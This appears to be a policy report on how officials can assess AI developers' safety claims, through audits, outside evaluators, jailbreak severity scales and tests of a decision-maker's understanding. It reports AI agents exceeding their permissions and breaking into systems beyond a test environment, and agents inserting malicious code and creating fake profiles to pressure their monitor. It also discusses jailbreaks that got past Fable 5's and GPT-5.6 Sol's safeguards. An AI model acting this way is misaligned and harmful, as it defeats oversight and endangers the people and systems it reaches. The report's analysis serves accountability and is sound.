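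Eleven days later, 22 Democratic members of the House of Representatives replied with 17 numbered questions in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). They also asked Anthropic to publish the logs.

Some of the members' questions concerned competence. They asked why neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the break-ins at the time, and whether Anthropic had checked Irregular's test environment. Others concerned honesty. The members asked whether Anthropic had found the incidents only because it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They also asked how many times in the past year a model inside the company had exceeded its permissions, and how many of those events Anthropic had reported to anyone.

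In their sharpest question, the members challenged the document's explanation of the incidents. Anthropic had classified them as failures of its test set-up and operations, not of the models' alignment, because the models believed the internet they were using was simulated. The evidence for that belief appeared to be the models' own written reasoning. The members pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had previously found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested its explanation in other ways, such as by examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the tests under changed conditions. This is a well-aimed defeater, and the members could raise it because Anthropic had been open about its earlier research.

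In their letter, the members asked Anthropic on what basis it could assure them that no similar incident remained undiscovered. They clearly did not accept disclosure as proof that the company had the problem under control. The letter does not measure how much trust Anthropic lost, because nobody surveyed the members before the disclosure. The members were also seeking hearings and federal rules, and the incidents strengthened their case.

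This gives companies an incentive not to investigate, because one that searches its records and publishes what it finds will face hard questions it might have avoided by never looking. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Legal duties can reduce the advantage of silence. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers, which the law defines as those with yearly revenue above $500 million, face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to report, a small sum for companies of that size.

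### What outsiders can check

An official does not have to rely on a company's reputation alone. The table compares five signs that a report is reliable.

| Sign | What it verifies | Who pays | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer corrects an earlier report | The developer admits and repairs known errors | Developer | Both versions of the report |
| A government institute repeats a test | The result holds when someone else runs the test | Taxpayers | The model, preferably before release and without safeguards |
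| An outside evaluator can publish disagreement | The evidence supports the conclusion | Developer, donors or a public fund | The unredacted report, the data behind it and staff who can answer questions |
| Evaluators work inside the company | Daily practice matches the report | Developer, donors or a public fund | Internal systems and meetings, for months |
| Anyone can repeat a test | The published score is accurate | Whoever runs it | The test and a released model |

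Corrections are the easiest evidence for a non-specialist to see, but they cover only the errors that someone has found. Public tests are easy to repeat, but they cannot cover models that a company uses only internally, and their questions can end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench.

Government testing can reveal what a developer has not. The House members cited a 4 August report in which the UK's AI Security Institute said that agents using Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it. The institute found this in its own test, so officials did not need to trust Anthropic's account.

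Independence does not guarantee competence, however. Irregular was an outside evaluator, and the break-ins began in its test environment.

California is considering evaluators who would work inside AI companies. No evaluator has yet published results from a permanent arrangement of this kind, but METR ran a related pilot in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement helps readers who cannot see the redacted text. Evaluators who spend months inside a company would see more, but they might become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day.

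*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how thorough an audit was. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. These levels could help a minister tell a brief review from a deep one. According to the paper, even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

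### A review that disagreed

An outside evaluator can show that a developer's claim is poorly supported. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and examined the "very low" rating for automated research. Anthropic had based that rating mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

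METR found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Every employee could have put the chance at 40% and still chosen it.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but not the employees whose answers were reassuring.
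- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic agreed to few changes that an official would notice. METR expected the company to make clear that one employee had not answered directly, so it removed its criticism on that point from an updated version of its review. The other faults and the "very low" rating remained.

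METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with the rating, citing its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. "METR agrees" and "METR finds the evidence inadequate" are therefore both accurate summaries, but an official who read only the first would learn nothing about the quality of Anthropic's report.

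The absence of public reports of incidents is weaker evidence than METR's tests. In its separate review of sabotage risk, METR also gave weight to the weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July had gone unnoticed since April. They involved other models, running without their usual safeguards, but they show that months can pass before anyone learns of an incident.

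METR's freedom to disagree also had limits. Anthropic supplied internal documents under a confidentiality agreement and could veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and did not use the veto. It also let METR tell people that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic proposed in June that outside evaluators should be able to say publicly whether they agree with a company, and that their funding should be free of conflicts of interest.

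Some later reports have had less scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body connected with Anthropic, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August edition.

### Auditing procedures and checking claims

Several US states now want outsiders to examine AI companies, but "audit" can mean different things. An auditor of Model M might check whether the developer followed its own rules, or whether M is safe.

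| | Audit of procedures | Check of the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer do what its framework requires? | Is it true that unskilled people cannot use M to shut down a hospital's network? |
| Evidence | Test records, approvals, staff interviews | New test problems, better tools, attempts to get around the filter |
| Example of a failure | The developer skipped 10 of its 50 test problems | M solves a problem that the developer never tried |
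| What a pass leaves open | Whether the framework is good enough | Whether the new tests were good enough |

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires leading developers to have an outsider confirm each year that they comply with their own safety frameworks, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The audit covers procedures, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it exactly. New York's legislators had approved a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry.

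Such audits can still expose a company that ignores its published promises. Auditors can usually agree on whether someone ran a test, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether a model is safe, because specialists have not settled how to measure many of its abilities.

California chose disclosure before audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach and warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The report gave the example of tobacco companies, which misled the public despite the available evidence. Senate Bill 53 originally included outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether large developers were keeping their safety promises, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*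 reported. Legislators removed the audits before the bill became law.

The Carnegie study, published on 10 November 2026, addresses the gap this left. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support the law as a first step, but argue that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also stress administrative-sounding choices, such as how detailed a company's framework must be. An auditor would have little to check if the framework were vague.

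In September California passed two laws on auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, as saying that industry could not "simply grade its own homework". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate who may carry out an audit, but they do not require any company to have one. From 2029 auditors must join a state register, and they may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations.

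The audits the register covers examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an official who sees "audited by a registered auditor" cannot assume that anyone has tested the model. A voluntary higher tier, for "independent verification organizations", requires expertise in assessing AI risks and could lead to closer checks of safety claims. These organisations must also report funding sources that could affect their independence. A company with such an audit may gain some protection in court, which gives it a reason to volunteer but also to look for a lenient auditor.

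On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would go much further. The state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). None of this is law yet, although the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue it (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Legislators would still have to decide who pays the testers, how much they may see and whether a company can stop them from publishing.

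## How officials acted on disputed evidence about Claude Fable 5

When an outsider's test contradicts a developer's safety claim, officials may have to act before anyone has settled who is right. US officials faced this problem in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.

### From launch to return

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Amazon's researchers found a way around these safeguards, and the government learned of their report within days.

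On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied even inside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cited an export-control expert who said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that the rules cover models customers use remotely.

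More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. The company's technical staff met officials in Washington the next day.

On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and to say who had helped prepare them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria. They requested a reply by 26 June.

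On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the government asked of Anthropic

Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened on 12 June before the order arrived. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the government's first concerns. Officials also said the company had told them its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

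A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

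Part of this conflict may be over wording. A company can refuse to withdraw a product within 90 minutes and still be willing to repair it, and an official could honestly describe that as brushing off a concern. Whether the government gave any details in the call is a factual question, but it is hard to settle because the people who described the call spoke anonymously and each favoured one side.

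### Why the government acted

Even accounts of the order itself conflicted. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which had also seen the letter, reported a reason: military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models. The letter probably named this danger, as the law requires for such an order, without giving evidence that Fable 5 posed it. That would fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details.

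In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions from a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He did not make clear what CAISI had examined before 12 June.

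Other explanations of the officials' reasoning rest on inference or anonymous reporting. Amazon's report may have persuaded them that serious misuse was close. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would reach Mythos through Fable, but warns that this claim rests on anonymous sources. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had considered export controls shortly before, over a South Korean company's access to Mythos, so they may have had export controls in mind before they saw the evidence.

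The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, which could have led officials to read Amazon's report more harshly. But even officials who liked the company would have had reason to worry about a public model with Mythos's hacking abilities, so the order does not prove they were biased.

The reasons for the reversal are no clearer. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cites an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that something had changed, which could be Anthropic's new classifier, its promises to find and report security problems, or a better understanding of the original finding.

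### What Amazon's finding showed

Anyone deciding whether to withdraw Fable 5 had to answer four questions. Public positions on these questions differed widely, and the government said nothing about one of them.

| Question | Case for a serious risk | Anthropic's answer | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe was the failure? | It opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos. | It exposed minor software flaws. | Independent specialists examine what the model produced |
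| Did it add capability beyond other models? | No public answer | No, weaker models could do the same. | Outsiders give other models the same tasks |
| How widely did it work? | Across Mythos's abilities | Narrowly, on one borderline behaviour | Testers try the method on many different and harder tasks |
| What would a fix prove? | The remaining risk no longer justified a licence. | The classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. | People who know about the fix try to get around it |

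The second column's claim about Mythos's full abilities comes from a Fox Business report that drew on administration officials. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the severity of the jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, as still contested on 26 June. It also quotes the administration's statement that the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". A credible source is a good reason to investigate quickly, but it doesn't answer any of the four questions.

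Anthropic's description of the finding changed. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned only that the model had identified a few simple, already known flaws. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. A legislator who had read only the first statement would not have learned about this code, the most worrying part of the finding.

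Anthropic still called the work routine and defensive, but it later listed exploit development among the activities with a high potential for harm that its classifiers should block. These positions may be compatible, since a short demonstration is less dangerous than an exploit ready for use in an attack, but Anthropic did not explain how it distinguishes the two kinds of work.

Anthropic's answer to the second question has better support. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also said that "by all accounts" the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 while those models stayed on sale did little to stop an attacker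 from getting this particular help.

This comparison doesn't show how widely the method worked. Weaker models could find the same easy flaws as Fable 5 even if the method would also let Fable 5 find flaws that otherwise only Mythos can find. Testers could rule that out only by trying the method on those harder flaws, and Anthropic's account describes no such test. The four House members asked Lutnick about other models, but they did not ask in any of their 12 questions how many kinds of task the method worked on.

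Anthropic also stressed that nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's own model card, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. A reader who saw only Anthropic's statement could easily think the safeguards had held.

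### What "over 99%" leaves out

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said that it blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would block new techniques, or even variations on this one.

Anthropic did not say how many attempts its figure of more than 99% was based on. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 attempts without a failure to support that claim. The percentage also does not show how likely an attacker is to succeed by trying repeatedly. Anthropic partly addressed this by saying that the rare response that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors use of the model, so it might notice the repeated attempts.

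The figure also leaves out the harmless requests that the classifier blocks, which Anthropic acknowledged would increase during ordinary coding. If the classifier blocked 99% of 100 harmful requests and 2% of 100,000 harmless ones, it would stop 99 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones. About 95% of the blocked requests would be harmless, including some from people trying to fix their own software.

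CyberScoop reported the figure as "99.9%", a change that lowers the highest possible failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

Anthropic added that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of a government view. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier alone can't easily explain why the government changed its mind.

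Outside evidence on Fable 5 arrived after the decision. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had held in its tests, while two competitors' safeguards were each broken for under $300. But safeguards that hold in one set of tests can still fail. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

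### Too little time and too few specialists

Officials had three days at most between the launch and the order. They could reasonably have acted before they were sure, because a small chance of attacks on banks or power plants can justify a short suspension. That argument weakens each day the suspension continues, because the disruption to users grows and officials have had more time to check the finding.

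A capable government team could probably have made its own comparison with other models within days, since Anthropic announced its first one on the day of the order. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate how serious it is.

The government may not have had such a team available. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience in frontier AI. According to Ball, senior officials had fired within a few days a new head of CAISI who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said the centre's other staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared, and could not communicate with other agencies.

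If that report is right, CAISI probably could not have given Kessler's bureau a thorough evaluation before 12 June. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is true, some officials must have been able to work on it. Ball also has ties to OpenAI, which had an interest in the argument because the government appeared to be restricting its GPT-5.6 model too. He still considered the administration's security concerns legitimate.

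### The case for and against secret criteria

No public standard existed in June. With one, Anthropic would have known what its safeguards had to withstand, and legislators would have known whether the government was treating companies equally. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Ball argued that even the administration did not know what would satisfy it, so it would refuse any request to release a model as capable as Mythos.

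The White House later discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but decided not to publish the details, Semafor reported in August. One argument for secrecy, according to Semafor, is that early access could help the government carry out cyberattacks and defend against them, and it would want to keep those uses private. Publishing the test problems could also let developers train their models to pass them, and could show attackers what the government does not test.

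Semafor countered that governments do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods, and that secrecy does little to inspire confidence. Legislators cannot judge whether officials applied a rule fairly if they have never seen it. Companies outside the discussions have a similar problem because they know less about the framework than OpenAI and Anthropic do. The issue became more pressing when Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

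Semafor's writer suspected that the government had little to hide so far because the science is immature. That is plausible, and it weakens the case for secrecy, because officials could admit that their criteria are provisional without revealing any hacking technique.

The good arguments for secrecy apply to the contents of the tests, not to the general criteria, the names of the offices that decide, or the time a company has to respond. The government could publish all three and keep the test problems classified. Anthropic did something similar in July when it published a detailed list of what its classifiers should and should not block.

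### A common scale for safeguard failures

In the same post, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers would add up a jailbreak's scores on four criteria to set its level, which they could then raise but not lower. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a similar framework, as Kumari reported in *Explained*. CNAS had suggested its own four criteria in June.

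| What the reviewer asks | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How little effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | Not a separate criterion |
| How easily can others get the method? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
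| Does it work in long tasks as well as single exchanges? | Not a separate criterion | Not a separate criterion | Depth |

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* says that the Forum scores each criterion from zero to three and treats capability gain as the most important. The Forum calls version 1.0 a work in progress and advises against relying on it while comments are open, until 21 December 2026. Officials therefore still have no settled scale in December 2026.

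Both industry proposals measure capability gain against what attackers can already get elsewhere. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that adds nothing scores zero on that criterion and is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably have received that rating if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right and the method could do no more than Amazon had shown. Anthropic thus drafted a scale that supports its own side of the June dispute. Comparing against existing capabilities is still sensible, because an attacker gains little from jailbreaking one model to get what another provides without a jailbreak.

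If jailbreak severity is rated against a moving baseline, one company's release of a powerful model with weak safeguards lowers the ratings for jailbreaks of every other model, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous. An official who sees a low rating should therefore ask which models set the baseline.

A rating also doesn't determine what a government should do. Two officials could agree that a jailbreak is "High" but disagree about whether to demand a repair or cut off access for hundreds of millions of people. The House members asked Lutnick what the criteria for restoring access would be and who would apply them. The government would have to answer those questions itself, whatever rating scale the industry adopts.

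## Summaries, reading guides and tests of understanding

Officials had at most three days to judge the Fable 5 jailbreak, which is too little time to work through a long technical report. Several groups have designed shorter documents and reading aids for officials with so little time. Health researchers have tested similar summaries in randomised trials and found that readers can like a summary without understanding the evidence any better.

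### A one-page summary linked to the evidence

One design lets readers start with the conclusion and go deeper only where they need to. Health researchers call this a *graded-entry* format. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, describe a version with a one-page summary, a three-page summary and a 25-page report. For Model M, with invented section numbers, the first page might look like this:

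| Heading | Summary | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let the company offer M through its app for twelve months | Section 1 |
| Developer's claim | During that time, people without hacking skills cannot use M to shut down a hospital's network. | Section 2 |
| Main evidence | M solved none of 50 test problems. None of 20 volunteers using M reached the ward systems. | Sections 4 and 5 |
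| Largest open doubt | The developer has no evidence that users cannot make M much stronger within the year. | Section 6 |
| Not covered | Skilled attackers and stolen copies of M | Section 2 |
| Outside review | None | |

An official with five minutes to read would learn that one necessary sub-claim has no evidence. A developer might prefer to list a milder doubt or leave that row out, so a regulator should set the headings itself and ask someone outside the company to check the entries.

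The *International AI Safety Report* also has a summary for policymakers. It covers research on general-purpose AI as a whole, so it gives background for reading a system card but does not assess any particular safety case. No published test of how well policymakers understand it had been found by December 2026.

Barrett and colleagues, who calculated how quickly confidence in a cyber inability argument shrinks, recommend presenting the result to executives in plain English, with a chart that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among scientists and the numerical confidence. In their example the numerical confidence is low, which they expect would rightly prompt questions. Separate ratings are a good idea because a single overall grade could hide the low one. However, they did not test the chart on executives, and tables did better than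 diagrams in the largest experiments on layout with students.

They also advise writers to state risks negatively, as a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of safety, because patients accept a drug more readily when doctors describe its risks positively. But negative wording made the development staff surveyed by Banuri and colleagues more willing to gamble.

This advice assumes that many officials lack technical training. As evidence, Barrett and colleagues cite a workshop at which British regulators from several industries repeatedly said they had too few technical experts and struggled to recruit people with a background in AI. They add that fewer than 1% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States go to work for the government. The British evidence dates from 2023, so staffing may have changed since.

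### Evaluation Cards

An official who wants to check a score that a developer cites can look it up in Evaluation Cards, a free online tool. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, report that it brings together more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. They designed it after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing technical and policy specialists. (*EvalCards*, from 2025, is a separate proposal.) The tool attaches four signals to the results:

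| Signal | What the tool checks | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes basic settings needed to rerun the test | Whether a rerun would give the same score |
| Completeness | How many of 28 items of documentation exist for the benchmark | Whether the benchmark is well designed |
| Provenance and risk | Who reported the score, and which risks the benchmark relates to | Whether an outside tester is truly independent |
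| Comparability | Whether scores from different set-ups or sources differ by more than 5% | Whether the set-ups were alike in other ways |

The default view puts these signals into plain language, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also gives each benchmark's purpose, main caveat and intended use, which helps readers answer the Stanford HAI guide's question about whether a test supports a claim.

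Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, so a warning about reproducibility is not a sign that one developer is unusually secretive. They also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so officials can seldom compare a developer's score with an outsider's.

Chance alone can trigger a warning about comparability, because the 5% threshold doesn't depend on sample size. If two teams each give the same model 50 problems and its true success rate is 50%, their scores will differ by more than 5 percentage points about 62% of the time.

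Officials could also misunderstand "completeness". The EvalEval Coalition, which created the tool, explains this signal in *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* as whether anyone evaluated the relevant risk areas at all. But as Reuel and colleagues define it, the signal covers only the documentation of each benchmark. A model could have perfectly documented mathematics scores and no biology tests. Officials have to check the separate list of benchmarks on the model's page to find out which risks anyone tested.

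The coalition gives officials some sensible rules. A blank means nobody reported a result, so it is neither a low score nor evidence of safety, and the tool does not certify any model as safe. But the coalition goes too far in treating every undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made", since Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the tester may not have recorded the detail.

One policy specialist told Reuel and colleagues that "it's huge" how much time the tool saves. The team still plans to test systematically how well people can use it. Even if it works well, the tool covers only test scores, not the argument from those scores to a conclusion about safety.

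### What health-policy trials measured

Petkovic and colleagues found six randomised trials that tested evidence summaries on people who make or influence health and development policy. Most of the trials used summaries of *systematic reviews*, which combine the results of many studies. Some tested a *summary-of-findings table*, which lists a review's main results and the strength of the evidence for each. Only three trials included questions with right and wrong answers.

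| What the trial compared | Readers | Understanding | Use, opinions or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full review alone, with a findings table, or in graded-entry format | Kenyan health professionals | No clear difference | Readers rated the graded-entry format more useful and accessible than the review alone |
| A new and a standard findings table | 284 health professionals, guideline developers and researchers | Much better on two questions with the new table, little difference on the rest | Readers preferred the new table |
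| Two other findings tables | Members of a medical guideline panel | Much better on two questions with one table, no clear difference on most | No clear difference in how accessible readers found the information |
| Briefs built around data or a story | US state legislators, legislative staff and senior officials | Not tested | Legislators and staff favoured different briefs |
| A brief with or without an expert's comment | Readers of international development briefs | Not tested | Some readers without an opinion formed one, but existing opinions hardly changed |
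| A research website alone, with tailored messages, or with messages and an adviser | Canadian public health staff | Not tested | No significant effect on reported use of evidence, but more evidence-based programmes with tailored messages |

*Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development* (Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues, 2013) reports a Kenyan trial run at a week-long workshop on national guidelines. As in some of the layout experiments, readers preferred a format that did not clearly improve their understanding.

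The formats that improved understanding mostly made a particular fact easier to find. The new findings table had a column for the difference in risk between treated and untreated patients, and the share of readers who could give that difference was 63 percentage points higher. In the guideline-panel trial, 58% of readers correctly identified the period a risk estimate covered when the table included it, compared with 11% when it appeared only in a footnote. A safety report should therefore put essential conditions, such as whether the safeguards were on, beside each result. These trials give little reason to think a better table would also help officials notice a faulty argument.

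The trial of data and story briefs on breast cancer screening found that legislators and their aides may prefer different briefs. Legislators rated their likelihood of using the brief built around state-level data at 4.1 out of 5, while legislative staff rated theirs at 2.5. Staff preferred a brief that was built around personal stories but included the same kind of data. An aide who chooses what a member reads could therefore discard the version the member would have used. These ratings are stated intentions, and the researchers did not observe anyone using a brief.

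Petkovic and colleagues conclude that summaries are probably easier to understand than full reviews, but that their effect on policymaking is unclear. The finding on understanding rests mainly on readers' own ratings. Sharp, Awang Baki and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, are somewhat more positive, reporting that three of their five trials found better understanding with newer formats. The two reviews share some trials, so they do not independently confirm each other. Sharp and colleagues also collected 126 recommendations for writing summaries, but only nine had support from both trials and interviews or focus groups, while 116 were based on interviews or focus groups alone.

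### Assessing what a decision-maker understands

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed checking the reader's understanding as well as the document. They worry that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because companies work under time pressure and AI tools can now produce coherent documents that nobody has thought through.

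In their method, the decision-maker has to understand four things, or "objects of understanding":

| Object | What it means for Model M |
|---|---|
| Safety justification | Why the test results are supposed to show that M is safe |
| System in context | M itself, the app, the people who use it and the hospital networks they might attack |
| Decision in its frame | What a release would allow, and what would follow if it were a mistake |
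| Choice of frame | Why the choice is between release and refusal, when the company could first offer M to a few selected users |

In this method, the fourth is a condition for the other three, because a minister could understand those three perfectly and still answer the wrong question.

For each object, the decision-maker must show five abilities. She must *explain* it in her own words, *reason* from the evidence to the conclusion, and *predict* how the argument would change if a fact changed. She must also *challenge* it by finding flaws, and *revise* it by working out what would have to change for it to support the decision.

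She then writes a *Personal Understanding Statement*, a small safety case whose main claim is that she understands enough to make this particular decision. For each part, she states whether she can defend it herself or is relying on someone else. If she is relying on someone else, she explains why that person deserves her trust.

The statement includes what the minister does not understand and whether her decision depends on it. She can safely record that she does not know how M's neural network works if only its test results matter to her decision. If her decision depends on how the volunteers' trial worked and she does not know, she can learn more, justify relying on somebody who knows, or decline to decide.

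Barrett and colleagues tried the method in a role-play about an imaginary robot manufacturer that wanted an AI agent to write its software. Over 12 weeks, team members played the expert and the decision-maker. They found so many problems with the plan to deploy the agent that they replaced it with a smaller decision to invest in better controls and more evidence. Writing the statements also exposed gaps in their knowledge, even though they had helped build the argument. One member wrote that a good argument can produce "the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives".

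Barrett and colleagues devised tests for decision-makers but did not try them, so nobody knows whether the tests distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who do not. In one test, an expert plants errors in a document and the decision-maker looks for them. In another, the decision-maker writes down a prediction before learning the answer. The team reports devising tests for all five abilities on all four objects, but the list for the safety justification does not yet include a test for revising it.

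The method may also be hard to use in government. If a minister records what she does not understand, opponents could quote the record against her, which would encourage her to leave it blank. She could show it only to an auditor, but then the public could not check it. Relying on others also has a limit. A minister may trust an adviser who trusts an institute that trusts the developer's engineers, which leaves her with no independent check, however well each person justifies trusting the next.

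### Five questions about Model M

A short test on the argument about Model M can cover the five abilities. The official would have the four sub-claims and the evidence in front of her. Each poor answer below contains a mistake that an intelligent reader could easily make.

| Ability | Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | How would you tell a hospital manager why the developer thinks M is safe? | "It thinks unskilled people have only two ways into your network, and M did not help with either in tests. It makes no claim about skilled hackers." | "Tests proved that nobody can use M to attack a hospital." |
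| Reason | Why does the conclusion depend on sub-claim 1, that there are only two routes? | "The developer tested only those two. If there is a third, M could fail both tests and still help an attacker." | "Experts supported it, so the rest must be right." |
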